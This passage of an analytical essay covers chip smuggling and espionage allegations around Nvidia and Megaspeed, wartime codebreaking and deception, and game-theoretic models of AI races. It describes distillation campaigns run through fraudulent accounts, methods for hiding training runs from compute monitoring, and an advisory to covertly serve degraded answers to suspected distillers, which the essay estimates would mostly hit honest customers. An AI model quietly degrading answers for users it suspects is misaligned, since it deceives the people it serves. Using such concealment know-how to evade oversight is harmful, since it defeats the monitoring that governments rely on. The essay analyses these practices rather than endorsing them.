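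If the *Times* account is correct, the briefing had no value for the decision it concerned, because Trump did what he would have done without it. His case differs from Stalin's because the reasons Swan and colleagues give concern the downsides of acting, and a president who believed the whole briefing could still have thought them too great. Nobody has publicly established what Alice Huang passed on or how much it helped China, so we can't say that he chose wrongly.

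American officials had less drastic options than a fight with Nvidia. One was a defensive briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign service is targeting them. Jensen Huang says he never received one, and the *Times*'s sources agree. Warning him could have alerted the woman under surveillance, which is a common reason for withholding such briefings. Swan and colleagues could not establish whether it was the reason here. If so, officials were protecting a source even though nobody with the power to act was using its reports.

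Megaspeed's chips are separate from the spying allegation and matter more for forecasting China's computing power. Trade records cited by Swan and colleagues show that Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia chips and technology between June 2024 and February 2026. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, servers included, that would be about 96,000 chips, more than the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated at Huawei's Horinger campus in August. Renting such chips to Chinese customers abroad can be legal, but shipping the most advanced ones to China without a licence is illegal. Megaspeed denies having done so.

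Here, too, officials had suspicions long before they acted. In late 2024 a Commerce Department official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, as if it were going to be shipped elsewhere. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*), but the *Times* found that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. The *Times* also reported that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). The department's export-control bureau told Reuters that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia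 said that it consults officials as any American company does (Hindustan Times, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*).

Several agencies had been pressing to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the trade blacklist, while the Commerce Department delayed, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in NDTV's *Trump Was Told About Nvidia CEO's Affair On Flight To China*. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in late November, about two years after the investigation began and less than four weeks after the *Times* reported the intelligence on Alice Huang. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the decision, but it suggests that paperwork did not account for most of the two years. A listing is a trade measure and does not establish that a company broke the law, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Alibaba, whose Singaporean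 subsidiary is among the seven, called its inclusion a mistake.

On 3 December Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he and the company had long denied. He said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any and had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for smuggling and, in a separate espionage inquiry, looking at Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that the department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, and that either investigation could end without charges. Two bills that would tighten controls on chip exports have bipartisan support, but Congress has passed neither.

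## How a rival adapts, hides and deceives

Acting on intelligence can reveal that one has it. If a company twice moves a launch to the day before a rival's secret date, the rival will start looking for a leak. It may then change its codes, move the work or drop a supplier, so the next report will be worse or never come. A rival that suspects nothing may also change its codes as a precaution, with the same result. The navies fighting in the North Atlantic in the Second World War went through this cycle several times.

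### The Atlantic convoys

Britain depended on merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoys. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, or U-boats, spread them in long lines across the likely routes and gathered them for an attack when one sighted a convoy. He directed them by radio from France, and his staff enciphered the messages on Enigma machines. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park could not read the naval version until May 1941, when the British captured U-110 with its machine and instructions. From then on, the Admiralty often knew where the lines were and could send convoys around them.

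The dates in the table come from *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977). The losses come from *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), except those for the summer of 1942, which come from the Naval Historical Review.

| Period | Allies reading the Atlantic U-boats' cipher? | Germans reading convoy orders? | Allied shipping losses |
|---|---|---|---|
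| March–May 1941 | No | Some | 282,000 tons a month (March–June) |
| June 1941–January 1942 | Yes, at first at once, later often after 1–2 days | Many | 120,000 tons a month (July–December) |
| February–November 1942 | No | More and more | Over 100 ships a month (June–August) |
| December 1942–May 1943 | Yes, after 0–10 days | More and more | Low until February, nearly disastrous in March |
| From June 1943 | Yes, after three weeks at worst | Little of use | Under a sixth of March's level by the autumn |

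Hinsley cites a calculation that rerouting saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, in the second half of 1941. The fall in monthly losses from 282,000 to 120,000 tons accounts for about 972,000 tons of this over six months. The rest is an allowance for the growing number of U-boats, which implies that losses would otherwise have risen to about 370,000 tons a month. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months. Hinsley credits Ultra with this too, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many supply ships there, but rerouting did not save the ships those U-boats would have sunk in the Atlantic.

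Dönitz wondered why his boats were finding so few convoys, but his signals experts repeatedly assured him that the cipher was safe. The cipher machine had about 160 trillion possible settings, and they thought that anyone searching through them would find the right one too late to use it. They did not know that Bletchley Park had built machines for the search. The U-boat command still took precautions, although it had not discovered that the British were reading its signals. In November 1941 it began to disguise the map references in its orders, and on 1 February 1942 it gave the Atlantic boats a new cipher, Triton, which the Allies could not read for ten months.

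It is hard to tell how many of the Allies' shipping losses in 1942 were due to Triton. The U-boats spent months off the American coast, where the defences were unprepared and many ships sailed alone, so there were often no convoys to reroute. The effect is clearer from the autumn, when the boats returned to the convoy routes and losses there rose steeply. The British could still learn when U-boats left port, because German escort vessels used the old cipher, and they learned from another cipher how many new boats were training in the Baltic. They therefore knew how many boats there were but not where they were, much as an analyst today may know how many chips a rival has but not how the rival is using them.

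Even after Bletchley Park broke Triton in December 1942, the information often came too late. Dönitz kept moving his lines of U-boats, so a decrypt more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background. Meanwhile the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were reading many of the radio orders that diverted the convoys. A British decrypt might lead a convoy to turn away from a line of U-boats, which might then move across the convoy's new course because of a German decrypt. Neither side realised that the other was reading its signals, and the Allies did not change their code until June 1943.

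By March 1943 there were so many U-boats at sea that convoys could no longer steer around them, even though the Germans had not discovered that the British were reading Enigma. Keegan (2007) uses the battles of that spring to question Hinsley's claims for the codebreakers, since the British lost many ships while often reading Enigma without delay. But Hinsley gives codebreaking sole credit only for the earlier rerouting. Much like Keegan, he also credits escorts, radar and aircraft for the victory of May 1943.

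### Protecting the source

Source protection means limiting how intelligence is used so that the rival does not discover its source. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over an enemy convoy whose course they knew, so that the crews would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed. After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, decrypts helped them find seven tankers and supply ships that had been supporting her. The Admiralty had meant to spare two of the supply vessels to make the losses look less suspicious, but British ships came across both by chance. The Germans investigated and concluded that their cipher was sound.

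Such precautions take time and leave some warnings unused. During the Norwegian campaign of 1940, Bletchley Park read many German signals, but the British had no secure way to send them to commanders who could have acted on them. After the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the Admiralty's codebreakers in Room 40 knew the German fleet's route home. They were not allowed to tell Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet at sea. They had to give the decrypts to the operations staff, who did not understand their importance and never passed them on. Beesly, a former deputy chief of the Admiralty's submarine plotting room, thought this deprived Britain of a second Trafalgar, though that assumes Jellicoe would have caught the Germans and won.

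A government deciding whether to use a report can weigh two quantities. It should act if

gain from acting now > added chance of losing the source × value of the source's future reports.

In the earlier worked example, a government received warnings that were right 80% of the time, and its response always worked. Responding to a warning reduced its expected loss from 31.6 to 20, a gain of 11.6. The source was worth 4.4 per decision on average, so if the government expects to face ten more such decisions, the source's future reports are worth 44. The government should therefore respond to a warning unless responding adds more than about 26 percentage points to the chance of losing the source (11.6 ÷ 44 ≈ 0.26).

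The figure of 44 is right only if the government will use the later warnings. If it always holds back to protect the source, those warnings are worth nothing. A government that believes a rival's next training run will be decisive has little reason to save the source, because it may not have a later chance to use it.

### What to hide and what to show

The owner of a secret capability has a similar problem, because the capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but a rival that learns of it may find a way to defeat it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare a new tank, which still works when the enemy knows about it, with a trick for disabling missiles, which may fail as soon as the enemy finds the flaw it relies on. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets,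 they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability ask whether it could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. In their account, states are more likely to reveal a capability in peacetime when they could replace it and the rival is unlikely to counter it. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a programme called Canopy Wing for interfering with the Soviet command system. The United States had nothing else like it, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so it made sense to hide the programme. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying. The intercepts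 were useful but replaceable, and the Soviet air defence force was likely to resist expensive changes to its communications. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can both reveal and conceal, by showing what a weapon does and hiding how it works.

By these tests, a developer should show its data centres and hide its methods. A rival would probably see a large data centre on satellite images anyway, and usually needs about two years to build one in response. It could copy a better training technique within months. A government with an AI model that finds flaws in other states' computers might tell those states it has the model, but it would keep the flaws secret so that they couldn't repair them.

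Large compute plans attract investors and may discourage competitors, so AI companies have further reasons to announce their plans and to exaggerate them. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Elon Musk, who controls the rival developer xAI, promptly replied that the partners didn't have the money. Satellite images later suggested that xAI's own claim of a gigawatt for Colossus 2 was inflated.

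The textbook model of two companies ordering computing capacity shows why a company might bluff. The price in the model is 12 minus the total number of units ordered. If one company openly places a binding order for 6 units, its rival orders 3, and the first company earns 18. If it could convince the rival that it had ordered 6 while secretly ordering 4.5, the rival would still order 3, the price would be 12 − 7.5 = 4.5, and the company would earn 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. Since a successful bluff pays better than the truth, the rival should not believe an order it can't check. Satellite images therefore also help an honest builder, because they can help its rival distinguish its plans from a bluff.

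A rival that believes an exaggeration may waste money, which is sometimes the aim. An article in War on the Rocks says the United States successfully used disclosures in this way against the Soviet Union, including the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. But the rival may also try harder. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which fed the American fear of a missile gap and the build-up that followed.

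### Turning a trusted source

A rival that discovers a source may leave it in place and feed it false reports. By 1944 MI5, the British security service, had caught Germany's agents in Britain and used many of them as double agents. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main invasion near Calais, so they invented an army group in south-east England, under General Patton, that would supposedly carry it out. The double agents reported its movements to the Germans.

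The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo. He told his German controllers that he ran a network of more than twenty informants, all of them invented. He earned their trust with true reports that were either harmless or timed to arrive too late. On the night of the landings, MI5 let him send a warning that could no longer do any damage. Three days later, on 9 June, he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come. Germany kept strong forces near Calais well into July and awarded him the Iron Cross.

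The Allies could tell from decrypts how well the deception was working. In late May the decrypts showed reinforcements going to Normandy, so it was not working perfectly, but Hinsley writes that the Germans remained "radically uncertain" about the place and time. It is hard to know how much of this was Pujol's doing, because Calais is the nearest French port to England and many German commanders had expected the landing there before he told them anything.

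In the earlier example, a perfect source was worth 9 to a government whose response always works. Suppose that the rival has gained control of the source and reverses every report, and that the government still trusts it. It prepares whenever no run is coming, at an expected cost of 0.7 × 20 = 14, and does nothing when one is, at a cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15. Its expected loss is 29, compared with 15 if it had no source at all, so the source is now worth −14. If there is a probability p that the rival controls the source, following its reports is worth

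9 × (1 − p) − 14 × p = 9 − 23p,

which is positive as long as p is below about 39%. A government that judges the risk to be higher can ignore the source and lose nothing. Only one that trusts it too much is worse off. And a real double agent, like Pujol, is mostly accurate until the report that matters, so a good record is weak evidence that a source is genuine.

A country that learns what a rival's spies are looking for can use that knowledge to mislead them. In the 1980s French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, which revealed most of what the KGB, the Soviet security service, was collecting on Western technology. According to Green and Long, the United States allegedly used the dossier to feed the Soviets misleading data, including data on stealth aircraft. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter stealth, although the Soviets knew that stealth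 worked.

### Ways to hide an AI programme

A developer could spread a training run over several sites so that none of them looks large enough for it. The chips that train a model normally have to exchange results after every step, each lasting seconds, so developers prefer to keep them together. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo technique lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes in portions while training continues and rounds them to 4 bits per number. Clark reported in *Import AI 398* in February 2025 that this reduced the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with little effect on quality. He warned that such methods undermine policies that rely on watching large data centres. DeepMind had simulated training models with up to 100 billion parameters, but the models it had actually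 trained had at most 4 billion, far too few for a leading model even then.

A developer that spreads its chips across several sites still needs as many chips and as much electricity, so it can hide the size of its programme better than its existence. Suppose analysts find 90% of 100-megawatt sites but half of 20-megawatt ones. If the developer replaces one large site with five small ones, analysts will find 50 megawatts on average. The chance that they find none of the five is 3% (0.5⁵), as is the chance that they find them all. The developer also needs five grid connections and five sets of staff, and a fault at one site can delay work at the others.

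Renting chips abroad hides them from anyone who counts data centres in the developer's country. Chinese companies have rented chips in Southeast Asia through Megaspeed. But the supplier knows who its customer is, and a foreign government may be able to cut off the supply. In November 2026 the Trump administration announced that overseas data centres would soon need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia or Iran.

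Leasing capacity at home without announcing it is cheaper, and it can hide who uses a known site, such as the one in Ulanqab that may serve ByteDance. But a developer cannot impress investors with a secret lease, and developers that sell shares to the public have to disclose a lot of information, as MiniMax and Z.ai did.

Buyers who expect export controls can order chips before the controls take effect. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, about $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. The United States extended its controls in October 2023, before most of the deliveries were due. The longer a government debates a control in public, the more chips its rival can buy, so a leak about export policy may be worth more to a Chinese developer than one about an American training run. Stockpiling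 is expensive, though, because chips become outdated. If new chips deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year, a buyer who stocks up two years early gets about half as much computing for the same money, which is still much better than having no chips.

Finally, a developer can restrict what its own staff know. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI employees working on its first reasoning model had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Such restrictions make a single leak less damaging, but they also keep useful knowledge from people who could apply it. Green and Long describe American war games in which most players know only that the secret weapons they are supposed to use will work. Holmes points out that a secret weapon may perform badly because nobody has practised with it.

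The physicist Richard Feynman described how much such secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. He took over a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines for the bomb project without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they worked nights, invented better methods and solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman may have embellished the story, and the group would probably have improved with practice anyway. But even a much smaller delay could set a developer back more than learning its plans would help a rival.

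### China's chip-acquisition team

In November 2026 Buckley and Barnes reported for the *New York Times* that China's Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency, had been running a campaign to obtain advanced chips for at least two years. The minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team that reports directly to him. It helps Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them into the country, and collects intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. These details come from unnamed current and former officials of other governments. Chen's articles in Communist Party journals confirm that he considers fighting Western technology "blockades" an important duty of his ministry, but they do not mention smuggling. China has rejected the related espionage claims as "pure fabrication".

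Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips* summarises an earlier *Times* investigation, which found that about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding passed through companies linked to family or associates of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. The research did not establish that the Chinese military had used computing power from the data centres involved.

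Smugglers do move chips to China, whether or not the ministry helps them. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) describes a network that removed Nvidia's labels in an American warehouse and replaced them with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". At $50,000 per chip, $160 million would buy 3,200 chips, with about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated at Huawei's Horinger campus in August 2026. A single seizure reveals little about the total amount smuggled, because successful smugglers aren't caught. Buyers of smuggled chips have to cover middlemen's fees, and Nvidia says that it does not support or repair diverted products. If the ministry's team works as the officials claim, it also gives American counterintelligence an opportunity similar to the one the Farewell Dossier provided, because anyone who learns what the team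 is looking for can offer it bad chips or false delivery schedules.

### Altering answers for suspected distillers

American AI companies can already deceive rivals that distill their models, because distillation requires millions of outputs from a better model and that model's owner controls them. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used a grey market of intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

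The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly for suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a company can show less of the model's reasoning, vary how the model reaches a correct answer, or switch the user to a weaker model without telling them. The answers may still be right, but they make poorer training material. Secrecy matters here, as it did in the Atlantic, because a distiller whose account is closed knows at once that it needs another. A company that quietly watches the account can also learn which skills the rival wants for its next model.

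The distillers also adapt. CyberInsider reports that MiniMax redirected its activity to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies describe distillers switching automatically to another route when one is blocked, and checking for altered answers. These checks take time and money, and the distiller has to throw away suspicious data that may be good.

China denies the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry, and the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called them unfounded, according to CNN. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions. Anthropic, one of the companies affected, had earlier accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation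 attacks* attributes each campaign to a particular developer with high confidence, based partly on internet addresses. Anthropic also uses the finding to argue for export controls, which it already favoured. The practice extends beyond China. OpenAI says Musk admitted in court to using its outputs to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

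The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the list does not explain the original R1, the version that shook the stock market. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final run, though many people repeated it without that qualification.

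Altering answers can also hurt the companies that do it, because honest customers can resemble distillers. Both may use an account around the clock and up to its limit. If 1% of 100,000 heavily used accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the honest accounts will flag 950 distillers and 1,980 honest customers. About two-thirds of the accounts that receive worse answers without being told will then belong to honest customers.

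## When knowing the rival's position makes a race safer or more dangerous

Intelligence can help the side that holds it and still leave both sides less safe. A company that learns its rival is close behind may skip safety tests to win, and if its untested AI causes a disaster, the rival suffers too. A company that learns its rival is far behind may take more care. Four models from 2013 to 2026 give different answers about which effect is stronger, mainly because they make different assumptions about luck and about what the rivals can see.

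### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

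A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. That would give the second team an expected payoff of at most s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It will stay behind as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, so the leader can afford

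safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.2. The second team's expected payoff would then be almost 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it let the leader win. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution.

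Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even that, which they think is close to real AI research, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 4 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
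|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/2e | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | own capability/(1 + e) | 33% | 8% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's each expect an even chance of winning, so neither feels desperate. When teams know only their own capability, weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the race is dangerous if the teams are similar in strength, even if both are strong. If μ is large, meaning that capability matters much more than skipping precautions, two teams are rarely both weak but are more often similar in strength. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to a little over half if they are public.

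Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information makes a race more dangerous. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, two teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than two that each know only their own (last column).

### When luck matters

A team with a slightly higher score does not always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the earlier model but add luck. Two states, i and j, choose safety levels sᵢ and sⱼ. With enmity now written as η, state i expects a payoff of

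sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins).

Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning follows a logistic curve:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 98% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

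Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by cutting corners. If two states are equal and both choose safety s, a small cut of size c raises a state's chance of winning by mc/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it. But the cut also makes its AI less safe in the half of cases in which it wins anyway, which costs c/2. The gain and the cost balance when

s = 2/(mη), again up to a maximum of 1.

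With enmity of 0.9, equals take every precaution as long as m is below about 2.2. Solving the model for equals and for a leader whose capability is 1 higher gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness m | Equal states | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

In the race with a wide gap, the leader takes every precaution, and the remaining risk comes from the follower, which cuts corners and sometimes wins. Public knowledge of the rivals' positions therefore makes a race safer when they are far apart and more dangerous when they are close, and the added danger is much greater in a decisive race.

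If capabilities are private, a weak state cuts corners because it assumes it is behind, even when its rival is no stronger. Lowering decisiveness (m) reduces this risk less than it reduces the risk in a close public race. The states in a private race are usually some way apart, so a small change in m hardly affects who wins, and they change their behaviour slowly. In a close public race, the advantage of a small lead shrinks quickly as m falls, and both states soon become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9 and found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning.

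In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the model without luck would not predict. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. If AI follows the same course, openness would help early on but do harm near the end, when rivals most want to know each other's positions. Rivals act on how decisive they believe the race is, so exaggerated claims about imminent breakthroughs could also make them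 cut corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for historical examples of their results. They treat the missile gap as a race in which the United States hurried because it wrongly believed it was behind. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The cases fit the results only loosely, because they show how fast states built weapons rather than which precautions they dropped.

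### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The rate of this risk, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced firm's technology.

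A firm that carries on a little longer raises all its later profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. It should therefore stop when

proportional gain from advancing = disaster hazard.

Suppose that advancing raises a firm's profits by 10% a year, whatever its rival does, and that the hazard after t years is 0.02t. The firm stops when the two rates are equal (0.02t = 0.1), which is after five years. By then the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25, so the chance of a disaster along the way is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. If the firms raced for ten years, the chance would be 63%.

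If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond year five. At that point, a firm left alone in the race would stop because the gain no longer justifies the risk, so each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too.

Five years is still too long for the firms' own good. If each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profits by 4% a year, advancing together raises each firm's profits by only 6% a year. Both would do best if they stopped together in year three, when the cumulative chance of a disaster is about 9%. But if one stops then, the other gains by carrying on alone until year five, even when each has perfect information about the other.

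Slower detection makes the race more dangerous. When one firm stops first, its rival pulls ahead and the danger continues until the rival notices. If detection is slow enough, a firm never gains by stopping first against a rival that will race until it learns the firm has stopped, so both may race until there is a disaster. If detection is faster, they always stop eventually, but each wants to stop second, so they race too long by a time roughly proportional to the detection delay.

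Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with much larger rates. Advancing raises a firm's profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The hazard is always 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster within a year), and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. At these rates, both firms should stop immediately. When each is sure the other is rational, they can get stuck in an endless race only if detection takes more than 15 years on average.

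Firms are much more likely to get stuck in a race when they doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival may never stop, and measure trust by the probability that the rival is rational. With low trust, both firms always race until disaster. With medium trust, rational firms may both stop immediately, but they may also race forever, since neither wants to stop first. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

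The trust that firms need depends on the detection delay. At the rates above, the formulas give:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result if trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | They may stop together |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | They race until disaster |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% | Stopping first can pay |

Two firms that plan to stop on the same known date are each tempted to continue until they confirm that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes three years, waiting for it is dangerous, so they may as well keep to the plan. If it takes one year, waiting is the better choice, so both firms wait and the plan collapses. If it takes three months, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and stop too. At 8% trust, early stopping is impossible when confirmation takes between about six months and two and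 a half years.

At this level of trust, the only safe outcome would disappear if both sides' intelligence services cut their detection time from three years to one. Even with instant detection, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 32% at 8% trust.

### Pacing and the deployment lag

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing the frontier, which asks less of companies than stopping for good. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published the same month, models this idea. Each of two firms can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is a hazard of disaster only while the more capable AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

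Let a firm's profits grow by α for each unit of its own progress and fall by β for each unit of its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant once AI has got ahead of safety research. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), it is too low to restrain either firm, and they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can pace, and racing at full speed regardless of the situation is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two limits, either can happen. With g = 0.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the limits are 3% and 5% a year. A greater hazard makes restraint easier because the firms have more to fear from a race.

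The model assumes at first that firms see each other's capabilities immediately. With a deployment lag, a firm's internal progress stays hidden until release, so a firm that breaks the common pace can race unseen for the whole lag, L. By the time its rival notices, it has a lead of

L × (1 − g).

With a lag of eight months and g = 0.5, the cheater gains a lead equal to four months of development at full speed. The rival can respond by racing as well, and that threat deters cheating. But the rival can't win back the lead, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

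The longest lag at which firms can still pace depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of up to about nine months if the hazard is 3.1%, and more than nine years if it is 4%. At 5% or above, the firms can pace however long the lag is, and below 3% they cannot pace at all. In this example, a few months of secrecy matter only when the hazard is barely high enough for pacing, though the tolerable lags would be much shorter if profits grew faster.

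The calculation probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden model gives its developer no benefit and endangers nobody until its release. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research may speed up that research immediately, and could have an accident with the model. Outside evaluators could shorten the lag if the companies let them in.

### An experiment on falling behind

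People do not always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an AI race online in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step. Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and also earned more that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two companies shared if they were tied.

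Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group.

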